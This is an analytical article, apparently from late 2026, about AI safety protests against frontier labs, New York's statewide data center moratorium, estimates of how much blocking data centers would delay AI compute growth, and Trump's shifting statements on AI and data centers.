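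### March, July and September

The first march, on Saturday, March 21, began outside Anthropic and went on to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Futurism put the crowd at nearly 200, including former tech workers, researchers and members of PauseAI and QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported only "dozens" outside Anthropic, though more people may have joined later. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history.

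The next march, on July 11, was larger, with estimates ranging from 200 to about 400 people. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) shows the marchers crossing the Fourth Street bridge between OpenAI and Anthropic behind a "Stop the AI Race" banner. A week later, Humans First held its 142 protests, some with a dozen people. The safety groups could draw hundreds of people in San Francisco, where many AI researchers live, but their protests were far less geographically widespread.

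Turnout fell sharply on Thursday, September 17, when the group marched during Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters. They walked from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall, where they wanted local officials to declare an emergency over AI. Few people came even though Coxon's warning had drawn an enormous online audience and Coxon had resigned only nine days earlier. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, had announced the march alongside the news that Amodei had endorsed slowing down. The weekday morning schedule may have reduced turnout, and some sympathizers may have thought the labs were already coming around to their view.

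Some conservatives thought even this crowd was fake. Welborn (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, reposted an article from the site Legal Insurrection that cited the marchers' custom T-shirts and careful message as signs of "something other than a grassroots movement". But T-shirts are cheap, and a sponsor paying for a mass movement would have expected more than two dozen people.

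### The conditional pause

A conditional pause is meant to solve a problem that almost everyone at the labs admits to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says no lab can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players would both be better off cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Two labs might both prefer a world where neither trains a more dangerous model. But if one stops, the other can take its customers and researchers by continuing, and if one continues, the other falls behind by stopping, so both keep going.

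Stop the AI Race wants each chief executive to say publicly that the company will pause development of frontier models "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". This wording comes from *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026). Sloan joined the July march because the demand was so exact, and wrote that he would have stayed home if the theme had been "AI BAD".

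A lab that promised to stop training once its rivals did could keep training until then. An executive who wants to stop, and is held back only by competition, therefore gives up very little by promising, and one who refuses has to give a reason other than competition. If all the labs promised, they could no longer blame each other for the race, and governments would know that the companies were willing to accept a common limit.

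The trigger for the pause is less clear. In the version that Stop The AI Race published for the July march, every chief executive must commit to pausing "if every other lab does the same". If "the same" means making the promise, the pause begins when the last lab signs, but if it means actually pausing, every lab could sign in good faith and then wait indefinitely for another to go first. The labs would need to agree on which labs count as major, and on either a date or an outsider who could declare the condition met. If a single Chinese company refused, none of the American labs would be bound to pause.

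The organizers argue that the heads of the labs are already close to supporting a pause. They cite the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where Hassabis said he would be open to a conditional pause and Amodei said he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race. Somo's *Stop The AI Race March*, a listing for the July event, adds that OpenAI's charter contains a commitment to stop competing if another lab is closer to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental work. These commitments are weaker than they sound. Amodei's remark assumed a race between two labs, but others are competing too, and he wrote in his September essay that pacing did not mean halting training. In the charter, as published in 2018, OpenAI offers to help a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that is about to get there first, which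 would mean joining the leader's work rather than stopping development.

Someone then has to check that the labs have stopped, and most proposals for doing so rely on tracking compute. Suppose the labs agreed to use no more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in any training run, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years to reach that total. With 30,000 chips, which would draw roughly 40 megawatts, a lab could reach it in a little over three months. Inspectors could look for a cluster of that size, compare it with records of chip sales, and ask for logs of what each group of chips had been doing.

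The logs are essential because a lab could also use a smaller cluster of 10,000 chips for ten months. A cap would also have to fall over time, since researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. It would be a poor way to catch AI systems doing AI research, because much of that research consists of small experiments far below any plausible limit.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* also notes that the scale of the computing infrastructure makes any slowdown harder to monitor. The lab employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July wanted to address this problem first. According to Fortune (2026), they asked for internationally coordinated tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, and some experts compared the idea to nuclear arms control.

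Trazzi would start with the promises. Once everyone has agreed to a conditional pause, he told Campbell, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI". This is a weak answer to the technical objection, because agreement doesn't make a hidden training run easier to detect, but it is more reasonable as politics. Governments are unlikely to build an inspection system for a deal that none of the companies has said it would accept, and executives who had promised in public would find it harder to keep inspectors out. But the pause demanded is conditional on the other labs pausing "credibly", so a lab that didn't trust the inspections could keep training without breaking its promise.

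### The arrests on November 19

Protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters at 500 Howard Street on Thursday, November 19, the day the company's shares began trading. Pho and KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) both put the crowd at more than 100, while AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) puts it at around 100.

The November 19 protest was billed as Ban RSI, not as one of Trazzi's marches. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which Amodei gave in September as one of his reasons for slowing down. Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, gave the main demand as a government ban, a voluntary stop by the labs, or both. Neither Raemon nor Tadepalli (2026) names the organizers, but Tadepalli says in *The pro-Anthropic protest* that they planned it only a couple of days ahead.

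A different group seems to have blocked the doors. Around noon, dozens of people sat or stood in the entrance, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Private guards could not persuade them to leave, and the police moved in at about 2:30 p.m. Pho reports that members of Stop AI, which favors civil disobedience, kept holding signs around the building afterwards. Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter was among those arrested, but that alone would not make the blockade the group's action, since he had left in August 2025 after internal disputes, according to Morgan (2026).

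Police arrested four people. KQED wrote "around four", and the police department would not confirm a number to Focal News, but Lieutenant Mark Moreno told Pho that there were four and that each would get a ticket and a court date before being released. These arrests are easy to confuse with those in New York the same day. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that police arrested at least four people at the Nasdaq building in Times Square. Stop Funding Billionaires had organized that protest, mainly over the danger to ordinary people's retirement savings if AI stocks crash.

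Coxon and Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, were in the San Francisco crowd. Ladish said the next step was for governments to bar companies from developing technology that the companies themselves say endangers everyone. The protesters could cite Anthropic's own statements. The company warned in its filing for the share sale that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and it says on its website that self-improving AI is not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for.

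The demand had changed since the summer. Under a conditional pause, a lab would stop only if the others did, whereas a legal ban would bind every lab regardless of what it had promised. The voluntary half of the Ban RSI demand goes further and calls for Anthropic to stop even if OpenAI doesn't. Some Anthropic staff had raised that possibility, according to a New York Times column that Tadepalli quotes. Amodei rejected it and urged them to stop listening to outside activists.

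### Hunger strikes and blocked doors

Reichstadter had begun a hunger strike outside the same building a year earlier, on September 1, 2025. He sat near an entrance with a folding chair and a chalkboard and called on Anthropic to stop the race to general AI. A few days later, Trazzi began another hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Reichstadter lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. Morgan found that the strikes got a fair amount of press coverage but no response from either company.

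Elliot Callender, 22, started another hunger strike on November 23, 2026, four days after the arrests. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that he wanted Anthropic to stop work on self-improving AI, stop training AI altogether, and put at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. But TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that there were eight conditions and that meeting any one of them would end the strike. One was a warning that "AI might kill everyone", which would cost the company much less than the lobbying.

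On December 2, the tenth day, Pho (2026) asked in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* whether the AI safety movement was ready for drastic measures. Pho found that its members were less willing to act urgently than their descriptions of the danger would suggest. The question is a fair one for people who think everyone may die within a decade and respond with a permitted Saturday march.

Stop AI's founders met through PauseAI, whose code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law. They left to take actions PauseAI would not allow, and repeatedly blocked OpenAI's doors. The arrests were useful to them because a trial would let them present the extinction threat to a jury. Their public defender had Altman served with a subpoena on stage. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who helped block Anthropic's entrance in November, told Focal News that "nonviolent direct action at the location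 of the crime" was now necessary.

One argument against the protests is that the movement is too small. Stop AI argues on its website that nonviolent movements can win quickly when a large enough group cooperates, but only a hundred people took part and four were arrested. Blocking a door on Howard Street also could not stop shares from trading in New York. Another risk is attracting people who won't stay nonviolent. In November 2025 Stop AI expelled one of its founders after he hit its new leader, who says the founder told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". The founder then disappeared, and OpenAI locked down its offices after a member of the group alerted the police, although members said they knew of no specific threat. One of Stop AI's advisers asked people to stop talking about AI killing everyone by 2027. The group has since tried to talk more about surveillance, job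 losses and the resources AI uses.

Tadepalli wants protesters to be blunter, which they can be without breaking the law. He found the November rally far too friendly to the company it was aimed at. Some signs were inside jokes for AI researchers, and one speaker shouted "shut it down!" and then took back the microphone to explain that he meant only self-improvement. Tadepalli had helped organize the 2022 graduate student strike at the University of California, where most strikers liked their own advisers and struck anyway. Raemon is harsher about Anthropic's plans than about its people, and wants employees to spend their time arguing with their leaders or lobbying for laws that would stop the company. Both writers expect to persuade someone who works there. Reichstadter got no answer in 30 days, which is some evidence against them, but he was one man with a chalkboard, and they are counting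 on the staff.

### Compared with the bus

The two groups of protesters overlapped most in their choice of targets. Both went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The March marchers also went to xAI, while Humans First added Meta and Nvidia in October. Offices are a better target for the safety groups than for Humans First, because company leaders can grant what the safety groups ask for. Amodei could make a conditional promise immediately, but he can't give the residents of Imperial a vote, and the county board that could was 500 miles away.

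They also came from different political backgrounds. Reichstadter once spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest the end of the constitutional right to abortion, and Wynd Kaufmyn, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Morgan that for her the cause was about being "anti-fascist". Others, like Sloan, came for one specific idea and had no obvious wish to join a wider movement. Stop the AI Race joined a national walkout on October 20, two weeks after the bus tour ended. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United among the partners, but not Humans First.

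The crowd in Times Square in November had the complaints closest to those of Humans First. One person arrested there objected to surveillance and to AI companies "stealing water for data centers", and both complaints would have fitted easily into a speech from the bus. Humans First would have been unlikely to share the same person's accusation that Anthropic profited from atrocities by immigration agents.

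No report describes Humans First attending events held by the groups that marched on these offices, or the reverse, though individuals may have attended both. The known links are that PauseAI and Humans First both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, and that the Center for AI Safety, which helped start Humans First, belongs to the same wider movement as the marchers. Kremer also shared a panel with AI specialists in Berkeley during the tour, but Al Bayan does not connect the specialists with any of the marches.

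## New York's moratorium and whether blocking data centers slows AI

The marchers outside Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to stop the training of new models. Opponents of data centers were mostly concerned about utility bills, water use and noise. By the fall of 2026 they had won some of their fights, including a pause on large new sites across New York State. Labs need data centers to train models, so blocking construction might slow the labs down even if that wasn't the opponents' aim.

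### The order and the bill

Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers, Executive Order 62, on July 14, 2026, four days before the national day of protest. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's summary, *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, the state's environmental department must pause its review of incomplete applications to build or expand any data center that uses, or could use, at least 50 megawatts. Fifty megawatts would supply about 40,000 homes, by the same calculation that gave 270,000 for the project in Imperial.

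The threshold applies to the power a site could use, so a developer can't avoid it by promising to use less. A developer could still avoid it by designing a 49-megawatt building, or several if regulators didn't treat them as one project.

The moratorium exempts applicants whose applications the department had already declared complete, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). So the word "ban" in the headline of Izaguirre's *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* (2026) is a little strong. The order delays state environmental permits, and a developer who already has them can presumably keep building.

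During the pause, another state agency is preparing a general study of data centers' environmental effects. Quartz (2026) reported that the moratorium will end when the state finishes writing its standards, and will last a year at most. Without a new order or law, it must end by July 2027. The moratorium was apparently still in force in late September, when Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), a newsletter on opposition to data centers, cited it among the temporary restrictions giving officials time to write rules.

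The legislature did not vote on the order, but on June 4 it had passed a separate, broader bill by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill also has a one-year moratorium, but its threshold is 20 megawatts, and it includes rules meant to outlast the pause. The New York State Senate's press release *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lists environmental assessments, labor protections, and separate rate classes for the electricity and water that data centers use. A separate rate class would let regulators charge data centers for the lines and plants built to serve them, which is the central issue in the dispute over household bills. In mid-July Hochul had not signed the bill, and her office called it complicated. It is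 unclear whether she has signed it since.

Hochul justified the order with the same concerns that neighbors raise. "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," she said, and she also mentioned water and noise, according to King (2026) in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*. Neither these concerns nor the bill's listed provisions are about the danger of AI systems.

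Accounts differ on how much development the order stopped. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) gives a dollar figure in its headline, while Izaguirre's headline describes a state with hardly any data centers to begin with. The law firm Linklaters found that, as of May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025. By comparison, builders had about 7.5 gigawatts under way in all of North America's primary markets in the first half of 2026, a record, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, an article on figures from the property firm of that name. Requesting a connection costs much less than building a data center, so most of the 12 gigawatts would probably never have been built even without the order.

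Few other states have followed. As of July, lawmakers in 14 of them had considered bills to ban or delay new data centers. Six bills had failed and Maine's governor had vetoed one in April, according to S&P Global. A pause in Texas may matter more, because many of the biggest projects are going there. By early August, the state's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit. New data centers in Texas can still try to generate their own power, but that costs more and tends to bother neighbors.

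### $130 billion, blocked or delayed

Data Center Watch publishes the most widely quoted national count. Its *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The $10 billion in New York equals about 8 percent of that first-quarter total.

Data Center Watch describes itself as a nonpartisan research project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company. It publishes the totals and sells the project-level data. Its free first-quarter summary does not define a delay, explain how the researchers decide that opposition caused one, or separate blocked projects from delayed ones. The firm sells reports on political risk and benefits when that risk is high, which is a reason to want its method made public. However, it later reported a quarter in which its headline number fell by almost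 half.

In the second quarter, 45 projects worth $68 billion were stalled or canceled. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that these made up more than half of the large projects the researchers had started tracking in the period. The total for the first two quarters is $198 billion, but a project that stalled in March and was canceled in May could be counted in both. The number of opposition groups had jumped from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, according to Fortune (2026), but three months later it was only 843. The movement may have been running out of new counties to organize in, or the researchers may have spent the winter finding groups that already existed.

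Headlines tend to omit the word "delayed" and describe all the projects as blocked, as in The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* and Uko's *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (2026). Sightline Climate, a research firm that keeps its own database, was tracking only nine canceled projects in February 2026, and most of the others in trouble were merely late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). That figure is now old and the two firms may not count the same things, so it can't be subtracted from the 75. But it suggests that cancellations were a small part of the total, at least early in the year.

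Developers have cancelled some large projects. S&P Global reports that in July, Quality Technology Services dropped its 2,100-acre plan beside the Manassas battlefield in Virginia after years of protests and lawsuits.

Shortages of power and grid equipment also hold up construction. Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the 140 projects due in 2026 to run late, and *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists both shortages as causes alongside community opposition. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) still reported the upper end of that range. If a site faces a lawsuit and can't get a transformer until next year, winning the lawsuit wouldn't open it any sooner.

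### From a refused site to a slower model

Blocking a data center slows progress toward superintelligence only if three things happen in sequence. The developer must build the same capacity elsewhere late or not at all. The world must then have less working compute than it would have had. And the labs must respond by cutting the training and research that lead to stronger models, rather than other uses of compute.

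A blocked developer will usually try another site, and local officials seem to expect this. Data Center Watch's September briefing gives two examples. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted one after developers approached neighboring towns, though none had applied to build in Harpersville. Moving gets harder as more places do this, and Independence County, Arkansas, has blocked data centers through 2031, but a developer needs approval in only one of the country's more than 3,000 counties.

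Moving still takes time, and little space is available to rent in the meantime. CBRE found that only 1.4 percent of data center capacity in the main North American markets was vacant, and that customers had already leased 80 percent of what was under construction. A lab that loses a site therefore can't easily rent an existing one instead. CBRE also reported that construction was up about 25 percent from a year earlier, which suggests that opponents have not halted the industry.

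Developers can also leave the country. According to *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Blocking data centers in the United States therefore affects most of the market. It also gives companies a reason to consider building in places where residents have less say, which would be a poor result for anyone worried about oversight.

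How much blocking a data center reduces the world's computing power depends on whether chips or powered buildings are in shorter supply. If factories can't make enough chips, the ones meant for a refused building go to another one, and the world's total barely changes. A refusal does reduce the total if there are chips to spare but too few buildings with power, because the chips then sit unused. Both kinds of shortage exist, and which one matters more can change within a year.

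If total compute does fall, a lab with less than it wanted has to decide what to cut. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) argues that demand for AI output already seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A lab can therefore raise prices and limit how much its customers use while keeping the next training run on schedule, so subscribers might be the first to notice a blocked data center. A lab can't keep squeezing its customers forever, since they pay for the training, but doing so would protect the most dangerous work from cuts for a while.

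Losing one very large site could slow AI more than losing the same capacity spread across small ones. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the world's biggest single AI site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and that more capacity in one place makes it easier to train more capable models. Labs can split a training run between distant sites, but this makes training somewhat slower and requires more engineering. Giant campuses are also the most likely to draw opposition from neighbors.

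Finally, labs keep getting more from the same hardware. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's raw AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Better methods can make up for a data center that isn't built, though researchers need compute to find them.

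### What a 20 percent cut would do: an illustration

These effects can be roughly estimated. The illustration below assumes a figure of 20 percent, which nobody has measured.

Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose that total capacity grows at the same rate, and that refusals remove 20 percent of it at every date. The world then always has 0.8 times the compute it would have had. To find out how far behind that puts it, ask how long capacity must grow to make up the gap:

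0.8 × 2.5^t = 1, so t = ln(1/0.8) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.24 years

That is a delay of about three months, so the world reaches in April the level of compute it would otherwise have reached in January. The delay stays at three months however long the cut lasts, because the cut reduces the amount of compute without changing its growth rate.

The result depends on the share removed and on the speed of growth:

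| Share of capacity removed | Growth of 1.5× a year | Growth of 2.5× a year | Growth of 3.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 months | 0.7 months | 0.5 months |
| 10% | 3.1 months | 1.4 months | 1.1 months |
| 20% | 6.6 months | 2.9 months | 2.2 months |
| 50% | 20.5 months | 9.1 months | 7.0 months |

The last column uses an earlier Epoch AI estimate for total capacity since 2022, from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The 1.5 is a hypothetical figure, included to show the effect of slower growth. A cut matters less when growth is fast, because the industry makes up the loss sooner. Epoch AI puts growth at roughly sixfold in 2023 and sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, though they are not statistically significant. If growth did slow, each refusal would cause a longer delay.

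If the world's AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, opponents would have to remove 60 percent of it, and keep it removed, to delay that growth by one year. A two-year delay would require removing 84 percent.

Most of the projects in Data Center Watch's count may only be late. If a third of all new capacity opened a year behind schedule, every year, the world would have two-thirds of its compute on time and the other third at last year's level, which is 1/2.5 of this year's. The total would be 0.67 + 0.13, or 80 percent of the original, so opponents would cut compute by 20 percent if they delayed a third of the world's new capacity by a year. Sightline's figure for late projects in 2026 is close to a third, but it includes every cause of delay. The share due to protesters alone must be smaller, and relocation would reduce it further. For 2026, something nearer the 5 percent row, or about three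 weeks, seems easier to defend.

The answer depends on two assumptions, and it could be much higher or lower if they are wrong. The first is that refusals reduce the amount of compute but not its growth rate. If opposition kept spreading and slowed growth from 2.5-fold to twofold a year, the world would be about four months behind after one year and nearly a year behind after three. The second is that AI progress comes only from compute. If better methods also tripled what each chip could achieve every year (another invented number), the 20 percent cut would delay AI's effective progress by about six weeks instead of three months.

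### Anthropic's six weeks

A lab can also slow itself down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage from Amodei's essay. Anthropic moved pretraining back by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

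The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, gave a much smaller estimate. In its model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The three-month and three-day figures measure different delays, so they don't show how county boards compare with Anthropic at slowing AI. Three months is how much later the world would reach a certain amount of compute if every developer permanently had a fifth less of it. The three-day figure is how much later dangerous abilities would arrive if one company started one stage of one model six weeks late. During those six weeks, Anthropic's research would continue, its chips need not sit idle, and its competitors could keep training. A fair comparison would use the AI Futures Project's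 model to estimate when the same abilities would arrive if everyone's compute were permanently cut by 20 percent.

Lifland's other estimates suggest that the effect of a delay depends heavily on what is delayed. Amodei has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the group's model, that delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If Anthropic continued it, the group expects delays of about two and four weeks, respectively. That is far more than the group expects from the six-week pretraining delay, because the wait interrupts the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and does so again with each new model.

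*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Gould and Bostock were disappointed, because Amodei had talked about gaining "an extra year or two". The delay would be short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

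Local bans on data centers are unlikely to stop superintelligence. They are also a blunt way to slow the AI research that could lead to it, since they reduce compute for every purpose and let the lab decide which uses to cut. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the compute that labs may use for AI research, which would require a regulator who can see what happens inside the data center.

### Pressure on politicians

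A better argument for the protests is that they frighten politicians. On this view, it doesn't much matter whether the 75 projects moved to the next state, because the protests showed elected officials that voters will turn out against the AI industry. That may make officials more willing to regulate the models too.

There is some good evidence that local opposition to data centers could slow AI. In February, Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) called it the one thing that could slow the boom. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted a later Axios report that Republicans and AI chief executives were in "full panic mode" over politicians who had discovered how much the issue appealed to voters. According to TechSpot, legislatures in 30 states introduced or adopted measures on data centers' locations or their power and water use. Seventeen ballot measures advanced in the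 2026 elections.

But politicians who fear losing their seats don't necessarily fear AI. Data Center Watch, which has no obvious reason to play the subject down, found only limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections. Politicians also have easy ways to calm voters. Hochul has promised to seek the repeal of sales tax exemptions for large data centers. Other states have been making the companies pay for their own power lines or restricting nondisclosure agreements. These measures address the complaints people brought to the meetings, and none limits what a lab may train.

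That would change only if the pressure were aimed at AI models, and Humans First, the largest conservative group in the fight, mostly doesn't aim it there. The group supports neither a national moratorium nor New York's, and on the bus tour it asked for local consent. People who want to slow AI could still make use of New York's moratorium. A state that can make developers report their water use before they build could also ask what the chips are for. Permit files already record where the big clusters are and how much power they draw, which inspectors would need to know if governments ever agreed on a limit. New York has until July 2027 to write its standards, so it has time to add a question about training.

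## How Trump, the industry and Republican voters responded

Trump responded to New York's moratorium in July with a post calling data centers "Money Machines" and predicting that Alabama, Florida, Texas, Arizona and other states would collect the jobs and taxes that Hochul was turning away. He added the condition that the companies "must pay for their own Water and Power" and give anything left over to the state and the community. *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers* (Griffing, 2026), a Mediaite article, quotes this post alongside a much angrier one from August 31.

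In the August post, Trump wrote that communities would refuse data centers only if they wanted to "end up being backwards and poor". He said places that wanted lower taxes and plenty of jobs should "let Data Reign". He added that plenty of other places would take the data centers, and that China could hardly believe Americans were opposing them. He did not mention Humans First, whose bus left Texas 12 days later.

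The two posts are hard to reconcile. A resident who votes against a data center because the developer won't pay for its own power is enforcing the condition Trump set in July, but by August he was calling such residents backward. His point that refused data centers will go elsewhere also weakens his point about China, because if a data center is built in the next county instead, the country still gets it and China gains very little.

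In mid-August, according to Griffing, Axios obtained a memo from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators. The committee warned that Democrats were making data centers the "centerpiece" of their campaign against Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. It predicted that if Husted lost and data centers were blamed, politicians across the country would stay away from future data center projects.

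Trump also had a financial interest in Meta, one of the five companies whose offices the bus visited. His accounts bought between $5 million and $25 million of Meta stock on August 21, ten days before the "backwards and poor" post, according to Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026), which cites a disclosure released in October. The purchase is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't explain his policy, because he had been promoting data centers since the start of his second term.

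### From "hoax" to "too super"

Trump was at first even more dismissive of the fear that AI could escape human control. In September, after Amodei again asked for a slowdown and outside audits, Trump called concerns about AI safety a "hoax" (TechSpot, *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

On September 22, Trump told the United Nations that American documents would refer to AI as "super intelligence", and promised to encourage it rather than rein it in, according to *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026). A week later he signed an executive order making the change, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the beginning of an "era of Super Intelligence".

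Late that month Trump also brought the heads of technology companies to Washington for lunch and the signing of a voluntary safety pact. The 308-word pact, which he called "almost a constitution", asks the leading labs to adopt safety procedures and have their own staff check how well they are doing, but the White House had not explained how this would prevent an accident. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that investors and company founders welcomed the arrangement at San Francisco's Tech Week, held the same week the bus tour ended there. At an event organized by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, panelists praised the government's support for the industry and discussed how much of the defense budget would go to AI.

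The pact depends on people inside a lab being free to report problems. The day after that event, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a senior position on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the pact was "no substitute for hard law".

In early November Trump wrote that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". In the rest of the post, quoted in the tabloid article *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (Previty, 2026), he promises to work with states that want to become "RICH by having them" and says that "they are GOLD". The plural suggests that he meant data centers, since a state can have several of those but not several superintelligences. He appears to have been repeating his August argument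 with the new official term for AI. The post doesn't show that he has a view on machines that could outthink everybody, even though its statement of support, taken alone, looks like a direct answer to everyone who had asked for a ban on superintelligence.

Two weeks later, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in China on November 19, Trump acknowledged that the technology's risks needed careful management but said Washington would resist rules that stifled it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). *Trump on superintelligence*, by the AI researcher jacquesthibs (2026), quotes another of his remarks in its title, "It may be too super." On November 20 Trump told reporters that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's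 short official record of the meeting gives little more detail, so nobody outside the two governments knows what the guardrails would be.

Trump's administration has regulated AI more than his posts imply, which suggests he does not think the danger is a hoax. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier labs until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* that the administration already operates what amounts to an approval system for new models.

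### Loyal to Trump, against his policy

Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, campaigns against the data centers that Trump calls gold. She and Bannon blame this disagreement with Trump on the companies around him. Historians of Russia call an old version of this belief "naive monarchism", the idea that the tsar was good and would have helped the peasants if his officials had let him hear about their troubles.

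The explanation was easier to believe when Trump's AI policy seemed to come from advisers such as Sacks, but the August post was in his own style, and he signed it "President DJT". Kremer's more practical claim, that Trump can change his mind, doesn't depend on anyone having deceived him. If she hopes to persuade him, she has good reason not to denounce him.

The demand for local control also makes an open break with Trump less likely. A town can refuse a data center without any change in federal policy, and Trump wrote that the developers would find somewhere else. Humans First also rejected New York's moratorium, agreeing with him about Hochul. The two sides would be in direct conflict if the federal government tried to override a town's refusal.

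But this loyalty also weakens the protesters, because an official who knows his supporters will stay with him whatever he does can ignore their complaints. Kremer has to aim the threat at other Republicans, who can lose an election over a few thousand angry voters in places like Imperial or Box Elder County.

Between September and November, Trump went from calling the danger of AI a hoax to discussing guardrails with Xi. The speakers on the bus had said little about AI itself. His position on data centers, the subject of the tour, was the same in November as in July. The warnings from the labs' own leaders and the coming summit with Xi are more plausible reasons for his change on AI than a few stops outside offices in California.

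### The industry's case

None of the industry's main advocates seems to have responded directly to the October demonstrations. These advocates include the Data Center Coalition, the trade association for companies that own and use data centers, and Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In September, Sacks argued with Amodei rather than with the people on the bus. The industry has made its case to the public mostly through advertising, lobbying and campaign donations.

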